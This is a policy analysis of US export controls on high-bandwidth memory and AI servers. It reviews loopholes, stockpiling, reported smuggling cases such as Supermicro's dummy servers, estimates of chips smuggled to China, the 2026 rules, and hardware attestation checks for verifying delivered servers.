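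Another weakness is that the exception sets no deadline for returning the finished chips. The 60-day limit starts only when the exporter identifies a gap, so months could pass between a diversion and the first count. If a plant only has to confirm delivery in writing, the exporter may never see the finished chips.

### Would ordinary losses trip the 1% rule?

Suppose an exporter sends 10,000 stacks to a plant that builds them into chips with eight stacks each:

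10,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 1,250 chips

If the plant scraps 13 chips, the exporter gets back:

1,237 chips × 8 = 9,896 stacks

The gap is 104 stacks, or 1.04%, which is a red flag. If the plant scraps only 12 chips, the gap is 96 stacks, or 0.96%, and the exporter can proceed.

Scrapping a chip also scraps all its stacks, so the share of stacks missing from the count equals the plant's failure rate, however many stacks each chip has. The plant must therefore deliver at least 99% of the chips it starts, with no allowance for dropped stacks, test samples or faulty processors.

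That is a demanding standard for advanced packaging. If each stack has a 99% chance of surviving, 7.7% of the chips fail. The plant in the example would then scrap about 96 chips, and the gap would be nearly eight times the limit. To keep losses from bad stacks to 1%, each stack would need a 99.87% chance of surviving. Chips that qualify for the exception are likely to be simpler than leading AI chips, which makes the standard easier to meet. With two stacks per chip, each stack would need a 99.5% chance.

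A plant can also exceed the limit by chance. One that loses 1% of its chips on average would exceed it in about half of all batches of 1,250, and one that loses 0.5% would do so in roughly one batch in a hundred. Small orders are more exposed to chance, because one failed chip in a batch of ten creates a gap of 10%.

Ordinary losses would therefore often raise a red flag, unless the plant was unusually good or the product unusually simple. A red flag doesn't mean the exporter has broken the law. The exporter can ask the plant for test records and the rejected chips, count the stacks inside them, and resolve the matter without telling BIS. BIS expected only about ten reports a year. It may have assumed that exporters would explain most gaps themselves, or that few would use the exception.

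The limit would also let a plant that scrapped nothing lose 100 of the 10,000 stacks to theft without raising a flag. Where scrap is common, a larger diversion might go unnoticed. A plant that normally loses 5% of its chips would scrap about 62 from this order, and chance could easily move that number by eight in either direction. If the plant reported 12 extra failures and kept the memory, the total would look only slightly worse than usual.

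A lower limit would cause more false alarms without solving this problem. A more useful rule would require the plant to return every rejected chip or destroy it in front of a witness. The exporter could then account for nearly all the stacks, and the 1% allowance would only have to cover parts broken or lost before packaging.

### Millions of stacks bought before the deadline

BIS announced the HBM control on 2 December 2024, but companies didn't have to comply until 31 December. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung stacks, probably worth more than $1 billion, in that month. Huawei and Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had reportedly stockpiled another 6 million in the nine months before the announcement, while the US government was signalling that controls were coming.

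AI Frontiers calculates that the two stockpiles would supply about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each:

13 million stacks ÷ 8 = 1.625 million chips

That assumes every chip works. If 30% failed after packaging, as AI Frontiers assumes elsewhere for Chinese production, the stockpiles would yield about 1.1 million working chips. Both numbers are well above AI Frontiers' best guess of how many chips Chinese memory makers could supply in 2026, which is about 600,000.

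There is some reason to doubt the 7 million figure. TrendForce's forecast for 2026 works out to fewer than 9 million stacks a month for the whole industry, and Samsung is only one of three large makers. Memory dies also take about four months to make, so Samsung must have started work on stacks delivered in December long before the announcement. The buyers may have taken existing stock or collected orders placed earlier. The price also suggests older memory, since $1 billion for 7 million stacks is about $143 each, compared with more than $600 for the average stack in late 2026.

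A purchase made before the deadline could still have been illegal. Sales to most Chinese companies before the deadline would not have broken the new rule, but Huawei had already been under separate US restrictions for years. A sale through another company could also look legal to the memory maker even if the goods ended up with a buyer who wasn't allowed to have them.

These purchases were probably the largest gap in the control. A better custody procedure would not have closed it, because nobody has to return or count stacks that left before the rule applied. BIS allowed the month's delay so that companies could classify their products and prepare for the new requirements, but it also gave buyers time to stockpile.

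### What a teardown of the Ascend 910C found

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, had found HBM2E stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the Ascend 910C. Both companies said they follow US export rules. SK Hynix added that it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the United States tightened its restrictions in 2020.

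The discovery fits AI Frontiers' account that Huawei relies mainly on stockpiled Samsung memory and, to a lesser extent, on memory from SK Hynix. HBM2E has a density of about 4.2, so it falls under the control and doesn't qualify for the exception. After December 2024, a Chinese buyer would have needed a licence for it, which BIS would normally refuse.

A teardown is good evidence of who made a part and which generation it belongs to, but much weaker evidence of how the part reached the chip. The memory could have come from the stockpiles, from a distributor that resold it, or from a later diversion. A teardown also doesn't contradict the companies' replies. SK Hynix's stacks could be in Huawei's products even if SK Hynix sold Huawei nothing, because another customer might have passed them on.

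Batch records could help investigators match a stack from the teardown to a particular shipment, and they could then ask the shipment's first buyer what happened next. The memory maker knows where it sold its stacks, but without that match nobody can tell which sale the laboratory's stack came from.

### Memory exported on simple processors

AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies used the exemption for finished chips to export Samsung HBM attached to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. It doesn't name the companies, include replies from them or estimate how many stacks were exported this way.

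Whether these exports were illegal depends on when they took place and on what counts as a chip's main function. BIS gives no numerical threshold for the main-function test. A processor that does almost no useful work might fail it, but a customs officer looking at a sealed package could not easily tell. The count in the licence exception wouldn't help either, because the exporter would treat the product as a finished chip and not use the exception.

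SemiAnalysis believes this route has closed, because the revenue of the companies involved returned to normal. That is reasonable evidence that the large orders stopped, but it doesn't show whether smaller orders continued or other companies took over the trade. Western memory is faster and more plentiful than China's own, so the incentive to try again is still strong.

The January 2025 foundry rule offers limited protection. It presumes that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise. A foundry that does its own packaging outside China, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, can rebut this presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but only for chips without HBM (Bureau of Industry and Security). Below 30 billion transistors, the attestation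 doesn't have to mention memory.

BIS designed this test to catch powerful processors disguised as weak ones, not weak processors with valuable memory attached. The November 2026 rule withdrew the attestation option for chip designers that are based in China or several other countries, or have ultimate parents there, according to the National Law Review. The companies in the reported cases were Taiwanese, and Taiwan is not among the five countries the rule newly singles out.

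Until April 2026, Taiwanese chip designers could qualify as "authorised" if their foundries reported on them to BIS. Since then, they have had to apply for government approval, and they can keep authorised status for only 180 days while they wait. Vetting might expose a company with no plausible market for its processor, but it would work better if officials also asked why a simple chip needed so much fast memory.

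### Proposed fixes and the case against them

AI Frontiers recommends that BIS announce future controls with as little warning as possible, so that buyers can't stockpile. It also calls for an investigation into whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly broke the rules by supplying memory on lightly assembled products. To limit China's own HBM production, it recommends tighter limits on equipment for making HBM and a ban on unlicensed American sales to CXMT.

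The main argument against sudden rules is that the United States needs help from the countries where the memory is made. South Korean and Taiwanese officials control the airports, the export records and most of the factories. A government that learns of a new rule on the day it takes effect may be slower to share information or investigate its own companies. AI Frontiers accepts this trade-off but would put speed ahead of full agreement from allies.

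Allies have resisted the controls before. BIS left CXMT off its main list of restricted companies after lobbying from Japan, according to AI Frontiers. The Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron had a lot to lose, since it earns 45% of its revenue in China. According to Mondaq, the 2024 rules may also especially hurt America's foreign partners in the chip industry. If those partners see the controls as a way to protect American companies at their expense, they will have less reason to enforce them.

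Some observers doubt that tighter controls would work for long. Jeffery Chiu, head of the consulting company Ansforce, expects the restrictions to disrupt China's access only temporarily and thinks China can eventually develop advanced HBM itself, though perhaps of lower quality (VietTimes' *Công nghệ chip mỏng “bằng 6 sợi tóc”*). On this view, stricter rules cost foreign memory makers sales and encourage Chinese buyers to support local suppliers. But even a delay of a few years could matter, because each generation of memory is much faster than the last. Chinese companies have also stockpiled millions of foreign stacks, which suggests that they don't expect to replace them soon.

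Allowing H200 sales makes the memory controls harder to defend. Chinese companies can now apply to buy a finished chip with newer memory than the loose HBM2E that BIS would refuse them. AI Frontiers argues that the two policies support each other. If Huawei can't get enough memory, its customers have more reason to buy American chips, and the United States keeps some control over how many they receive. That argument depends on the memory staying in those chips.

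More enforcement staff would be less controversial abroad. AI Frontiers supports a budget request of $303 million for BIS, a 60% increase, which implies a current budget of about $190 million for the whole agency. It also backs the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill that would let people report export violations anonymously and pay them rewards funded by penalties from the cases. An engineer asked to design a processor that barely needs to work, or a technician told to record good chips as scrap, could reveal a scheme that counting stacks would miss.

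## How finished AI servers were diverted, and the checks that failed

Most public evidence of diversion concerns finished servers, whose AI chips already have their memory attached. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American maker Supermicro and that most of them went to China.

The smugglers in these cases usually told the seller that the servers would run in a country where no export licence was needed, then shipped them onward. Sellers and officials mostly checked documents and labels, and few of those checks could show whether the real machines were running at the stated address.

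### The cases so far

The Texas and Taiwan figures come from GZERO Media, and the Malaysia figures come from The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The Megaspeed figure comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. The Supermicro and Earthmade figures come from the US Department of Justice.

| Case, and when it became public | Alleged quantity or value | Route | Status in December 2026 | Check that failed |
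|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas network, December 2025 | $160 million of chips | United States to Hong Kong and China | One company has made a plea deal | Product labels |
| Supermicro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million worth sent to China | United States to Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia, then China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant not yet in court | End-user documents and warehouse inspections |
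| Malaysian seizure, June 2026 | 72 servers, about $13 million | Between two unnamed Asian countries, through Kuala Lumpur airport | Customs investigation | Cargo description, until officers opened the shipment |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 servers, about $40 million | To China in shipping containers | Several people charged | Probably export checks on the containers |
| Earthmade, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | United States to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | Owner charged | End-user documents |
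| Megaspeed, blacklisted in November 2026 | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Bought by a Singapore company for sites in neighbouring countries | Under investigation in the United States and Singapore | The supplier's customer checks |

Only part of this is established. The firmest findings come from the pleas in the Texas and Supermicro cases. An indictment is an accusation, and an investigation without charges, as in the Megaspeed case, establishes even less.

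In the Texas case, smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. Based on a plea deal by Hao Global, a company in the case, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of Hao Global's H100 chips as having reached China. At about $35,000 per chip, roughly the price in the Earthmade case, they would be worth $63 million. Much of the $160 million therefore either never reached China or isn't included in that count.

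Malaysian customs officers found the 72 servers on 5 June 2026 in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can change planes without formally entering the country. The paperwork described them as computer components. The customs department has not named the chipmaker, the people behind the shipment or its destination. The servers were valued at about $180,000 each, a third as much as those in the Taiwanese case, which suggests older chips or an understated price.

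### Supermicro: a buyer in Thailand and thousands of dummy servers

The indictment names three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use.

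Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them to hide the contents and sent them to China.

The scheme needed approval from Supermicro's compliance team. Prosecutors allege that the three men and the buyer's executives gave the team false records showing the buyer as the end user. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China in roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

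In August 2025, Supermicro audited the warehouses where the buyer was supposedly keeping its servers. According to prosecutors, the real servers were already gone, and the conspirators had set out thousands of non-working replicas. The conspirators later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection by adding labels and serial numbers that matched the missing servers. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker doing this.

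Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four offences, including obstruction of justice (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court plans to sentence him in September 2027. He had helped stage the dummies in December 2025 and lied to the visiting officials, according to 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not yet appeared in court.

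Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. It also doesn't show that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, since that figure covers what the buyer ordered. Supermicro is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). In August 2026 the company said an independent investigation had found that its current senior managers didn't know about the arrangement.

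### Earthmade: 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur

On 1 October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, a computer company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The charges cover server sales in 2023 and 2024, when exporters needed no US licence to send the servers to Malaysia or Singapore.

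Prosecutors allege that Lui used this gap by giving American manufacturers false papers about the servers' destination (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). In January 2024 he ordered 27 servers containing H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The shipment left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors cite a later email to a Malaysian government official as confirmation that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China (Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*).

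That order works out to $282,000 per server. At the same price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 H100s at the usual eight per server.

From January to October 2024, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. A company that runs a data centre would normally pay for its own servers, so the payments look like a warning sign. The manufacturers probably couldn't see the payments, because their customer was Earthmade. To check, they would have had to ask who was paying Earthmade.

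Lui could face up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts and up to 10 years on the third. He has not been convicted and is presumed innocent.

### What the checks missed

In both cases, the paperwork was in order but the goods were elsewhere. A signed end-user certificate records only what the buyer claims, and a dishonest buyer can sign one. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake property company and sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

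Document checks can still work if someone is willing to refuse an order. Gerut describes three people who allegedly invented buyers in Thailand and, in October 2023, ordered 750 servers for $170 million. One seller's compliance checks blocked the sale, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. The story they told the seller was much like the one in the Supermicro case, except that two of the seller's own staff allegedly supported the story in that case.

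Another weakness of the warehouse inspections was that comparing serial numbers with a list checks only the labels, which someone can move to an empty case. Opening a random sample of servers and switching them on would have exposed the dummies, none of which worked. This takes more time and needs power on site, but even a small sample should be enough when nearly every machine is fake.

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to let the sale go through. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

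Electricity might have been the easiest check. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required, according to Engadget. That number is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro orders contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Allowing about 1.8 kilowatts of server power per B200 and 1.3 per older chip:

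40,000 × 1.8 kilowatts + 40,000 × 1.3 kilowatts = 124,000 kilowatts, or 124 megawatts

Cooling would add to this. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a newcomer with a site that large would have been well known in the industry.

Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company says startups can use servers as collateral for loans that help them get data-centre space. It also says it follows the law as written, and nobody has formally accused it of helping smugglers.

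This argument has some merit, because companies do order servers before their buildings are finished. But a genuine buyer on this scale should be able to show a lease, a building permit or a contract with a power company, and asking for one of these documents would not stop the buyer from growing. Nvidia also argues that Chinese buyers don't need smuggled chips because Huawei's have improved, but that is hard to reconcile with black-market prices twice as high as those in America.

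### Megaspeed and a gap of 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, joined Nvidia's partner programme in 2023 and gained priority access to new chips. From its founding that year until November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites:

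136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

The missing chips could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, on their way to a site, or somewhere Nvidia didn't visit. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said he did not believe Megaspeed diverted chips.

Investigators have not settled the question. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises together in 2025 and questioned Alice Huang, then linked to the company as an executive. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, in The Korea Times, reports that Singapore didn't find enough evidence to charge her. Singapore is now investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, and the United States has opened a criminal investigation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says the chips never physically entered the country.

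Reports from Indonesia conflict. A senior official told The Straits Times that police had searched Megaspeed's local office and found server racks without the AI chips. The police said they had received a request from the FBI but had not yet searched anywhere (The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026)).

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the Commerce Department raised questions. More than a year later, on 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them. Three have Megaspeed in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

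Nvidia plans to hire three compliance and security officers, who will report to Jensen Huang.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

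The group made two estimates and blended them. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the range of results.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling starts from alleged diversions of 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It lowers this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may not have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumptions are that 80% of what is reported is accurate and that about 25% of smuggling is detected. It assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, but allows for the possibility that none did in the Megaspeed case.

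A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others:

141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000.

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sales from April to July 2025, when the United States blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers. The result is 700,000, with an even wider range.

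The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. It also gives two ranges, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote.

Another problem is that Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the alleged diversions. If all the missing Megaspeed chips turned up outside China, the rough estimate above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000.

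The Earthmade case supports the view that many diversions remain hidden. Epoch AI's list doesn't include the case's shipments from 2023 and 2024, which led to charges five months after the list was published. Two earlier estimates are broadly similar to Epoch AI's, but they offer limited confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the Center for a New American Security's estimate, which ChinaTalk also used as a starting point for its own.

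Smuggled servers also carry memory into China. Epoch AI's middle estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, each with five to eight HBM stacks depending on the model:

466,000 × 5 ≈ 2.3 million stacks

466,000 × 8 ≈ 3.7 million stacks

That is far below the 13 million loose stacks that Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled before the HBM controls, though much of the smuggled memory is newer.

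### Independent tests for legal sales to China

The case-by-case review of H200 sales to China comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January and also covers similar or weaker chips. The limits are 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a score of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. For the H200:

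1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 15,800 points

An independent laboratory has to test every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the chips' speed, memory capacity and connections, and may test a sample it chooses.

Testing a sample can miss a small number of misdeclared chips. If 20 chips in a batch of 1,000 were more powerful than declared and the laboratory tested 50 at random, it would have about a 36% chance of finding none of them. The laboratory would almost certainly notice if the whole batch were misdeclared.

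The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries. For each product, the total computing power sold to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. Sales to military users remain prohibited.

BIS has approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's MI325X, according to The Korea Times. The approved chips may not all be delivered, but their number is nearly twice Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips. Legal sales may reduce the demand for smuggled H100s and H200s, but they are less likely to affect smuggling of the faster B200, which Chinese buyers wanted most in 2025 and which the rule excludes.

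### Licences and customer checks in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless only certain approved companies are involved.

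Buyers in the five countries don't need a licence if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report naming the companies involved, their ultimate parents and the final destination. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report also includes the product's name, export classification, TPP score, quantity and date. Serial numbers are not on that list, so BIS could use the report to compare totals but not to identify a particular server.

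The rule also limits how much computing power a data centre anywhere can rent to Chinese companies. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP points to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each

The faster B200 scores about 36,000 points, so the limit is only about 330 chips. Connected data centres that work as one system count toward the same limit. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected data centres without reaching the limit at any of them.

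Exporters have to ask data centres how they check their customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the matter before shipping, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Without these rules, an exporter could avoid liability by not asking.

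The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that later starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company needs permission, even if it bought its servers second-hand. Existing arrangements above the limit need a licence by about 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. This could affect many arrangements in the Malaysian state of Johor, where Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, although Katten warns that BIS's explanation of the rule seems to contradict the exemption.

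BIS also says its older rules already required a licence if a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS is right, some data centre operators who thought they were renting out chips legally may have helped break the rules.

The rule requires chip packagers to get a licence for certain advanced chips, whatever their destination, unless the designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as authorised. Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a group of allied countries can't qualify as authorised, which rules out Israeli companies, among others. The rule could stop a front company from ordering its own powerful chip, but it wouldn't affect a smuggler who buys finished Nvidia servers.

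### Which past failures the new rules would catch

| Past failure | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| False buyer in Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, as alleged in the Supermicro and Earthmade cases | No, because it covers only declared exports to China and Macau | Possibly, if BIS checks the buyer before granting a licence |
| Dummy servers with convincing labels | No | No, because it doesn't require anyone to test the servers after delivery |
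| Salespeople carrying out inspections | Only for tests before export | No, because the exporter still gathers the information |
| Buyer without enough power | No | Possibly, if BIS asks for proof of a site |
| Mislabelled goods sent to China or described as parts | No | No, because smugglers wouldn't apply for a licence |
| Servers smuggled out of Taiwan | No | No, because Taiwan is not one of the five countries |
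| Chips missing from Megaspeed's sites | No | Partly, because new shipments need a licence, but nobody has to count the installed chips |

The January rule would have caught almost none of these failures, because the sellers never declared China as the destination. Its laboratory tests address a different risk, that an exporter passes off a powerful chip as a weaker one.

The November rule would have mattered most in the Supermicro case. OBON would have needed licences for billions of dollars' worth of servers, so officials could have asked early on where it planned to install them, though they might still have believed forged documents. Reviewing applications and visiting sites also takes staff. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for export controls in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce, according to Gerut.

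Companies could use the exemption for American companies to avoid the licence. Under the new rule, an American company like Earthmade could claim that it was sending servers to its own data centre in Malaysia. The exporter would only have to report the sale, and BIS would receive the report after the servers had left.

Host governments have even less information. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). He has asked the United States for a list of buyers so that customs officers can watch for equipment being re-exported. BIS could compile it from its licences and the monthly reports. If exporters also had to include serial numbers, an officer at Kuala Lumpur airport who opened a box of "computer components" could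 find out which data centre the server inside was meant for.

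## How a buyer can tell that hardware is genuine and untouched

A list of serial numbers helps a customs officer only if the number on a server belongs to that server. In the Supermicro case, smugglers put the numbers of missing servers on dummy servers. An honest buyer also has to worry about copied numbers, and about genuine servers that someone has altered in transit.

### Identities from the die to the server

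Each layer of an AI server can have its own identity, but only some of these identities are hard to copy.

| Layer | Identity | How to read it | How hard it is to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Production lot, wafer and position on the wafer | In the maker's records or, for some chips, from the die itself | Easy to copy the number, hard to write it into another die |
| HBM stack | Maker, production week and serial number | Through the stack's test port | Easy to copy the number, hard to write it into another stack |
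| Processor | Secret key set during manufacture | Only indirectly, through signed replies | Very hard |
| Board | Serial number on a label and in a small memory chip | By eye or with software | Easy |
| Server | Signed list of parts | With checking software | Hard to forge the list, easier to fake some of the parts on it |

The most detailed records start at the wafer. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that the company writes into a chip during its first test. The number identifies the chip's production lot, its wafer and its coordinates on that wafer.

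An HBM stack can also report where it came from. JEDEC's standard for HBM2 requires an identification register, which a processor or test machine reads through a slow port separate from the main data lines. It contains codes for the maker and factory, the year and week of production, and a 34-bit serial number. At the 104 million stacks a year that TrendForce's forecast implies, the numbers would last a long time:

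2³⁴ ≈ 17.2 billion serial numbers

17.2 billion ÷ 104 million stacks per year ≈ 165 years

A processor can read the register that holds a memory stack's serial number without disturbing the stored data. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, includes the instruction for reading it in its model of HBM3, so newer stacks probably have it too. A loose stack can't be read without power, but someone has to power it up to test it and could record its serial number then.

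Those numbers would strengthen the count in the US licence exception for slower memory. If the exporter read the numbers before shipping the stacks and again in the returned chips, it could catch a plant that had swapped them.

The production week could also help explain the Samsung and SK Hynix stacks that TechInsights found in Huawei's Ascend 910C. A stack made in 2025 can't have come from the stockpiles that Chinese companies built before the controls took effect. An earlier date would prove less, because someone could have diverted an old stack after the controls took effect. To read the date, the laboratory would need a working stack and access to its test port.

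The register has no signature, though, so a counterfeiter could build a part that returns a genuine stack's number, and a dishonest plant could change the software that passes the number on.

### Why a signed reply is better evidence than a label

Anyone with a label printer can copy a serial number. Some marks are harder to fake, such as the unique number that Micron inscribes on some of its parts with a laser. But a mark on top of an HBM stack might not last, because the packaging plant grinds down the top surface.

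A secret key is much harder to copy than a label or a stored number. The maker puts a private key in the chip, or has the chip generate one, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check the chip, the buyer sends it a new number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, and the buyer checks the signature with the public key. The private key never leaves the chip, so a counterfeiter who has copied every label and stored number still can't produce the right reply. If the reply also covers the chip's built-in software, engineers call the process attestation.

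The challenge has to be new each time, or someone could record an old reply and play it back. A random 16-byte challenge has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a recorded reply almost certainly won't match a new challenge.

Google developed a security chip called Titan to give each machine in its data centres a strong identity, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. Each chip receives a non-secret serial number at the factory and then generates its own key. Google registers the identity in a secure database at another site (Cadence).

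A signed reply still proves only that a chip with the right key answered. A dummy server with a hidden network link could pass the challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else and send back its answer. A buyer can prevent this by cutting off all outside connections during the test. (After delivery, timing the replies can help to locate the chip.)

### Checking a delivered server

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, has published a detailed example of a receiving check. Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, built it with Dell, HP, Intel and other companies and tried it on laptops and servers. For an AI server, a similar check would work like this:

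1. At the factory, the maker lists the server's parts, with their models and serial numbers, and signs the list. The list also identifies the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own key, so nobody can reuse the list for another server.
2. The buyer connects the delivered server to a quarantine network, separate from its other machines.
3. Checking software verifies the maker's signature on the list.
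4. The software sends fresh challenges, and the TPM and any other parts with keys sign them.
5. The software reads the models and serial numbers of the installed parts.
6. The software compares them with the signed list. If they match, the server can go into use. If they don't, it stays in quarantine until someone explains the difference.

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, sets the format for signed lists of a machine's components, which it calls platform certificates. Some differences between the list and the machine are innocent, as when a reseller adds memory, and the format allows the reseller to record the change in an additional certificate. Any company can issue certificates, so the buyer has to decide whose signatures to trust.

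The clearest demonstration of the challenge step used Seagate's hard drives. The checking software sent the drive a timestamp, and the drive signed it. The checking software then sent a random 16-byte number to check the drive's built-in software. The random number is safer because someone with brief access to a genuine drive could get the drive to sign future timestamps in advance.

Most other parts reported only a model and serial number. The check would detect a replacement with a different number, but it could miss a counterfeit that copied the original number. Boyens and colleagues didn't have a hostile team try to defeat the system, and some of the software was experimental. Their project shows that the check is practical, but provides much weaker evidence that the check would stop a skilled attacker.

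### Is the memory on the list?

HBM stacks are mostly missing from these records. In the NIST project, Intel's tool scanned parts including the main processor, ordinary memory modules, drives and power supplies, but its list included neither graphics processors nor HBM. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) has codes for graphics processors and several kinds of memory, but none for HBM. A maker could still record a stack as general memory or use another set of codes.

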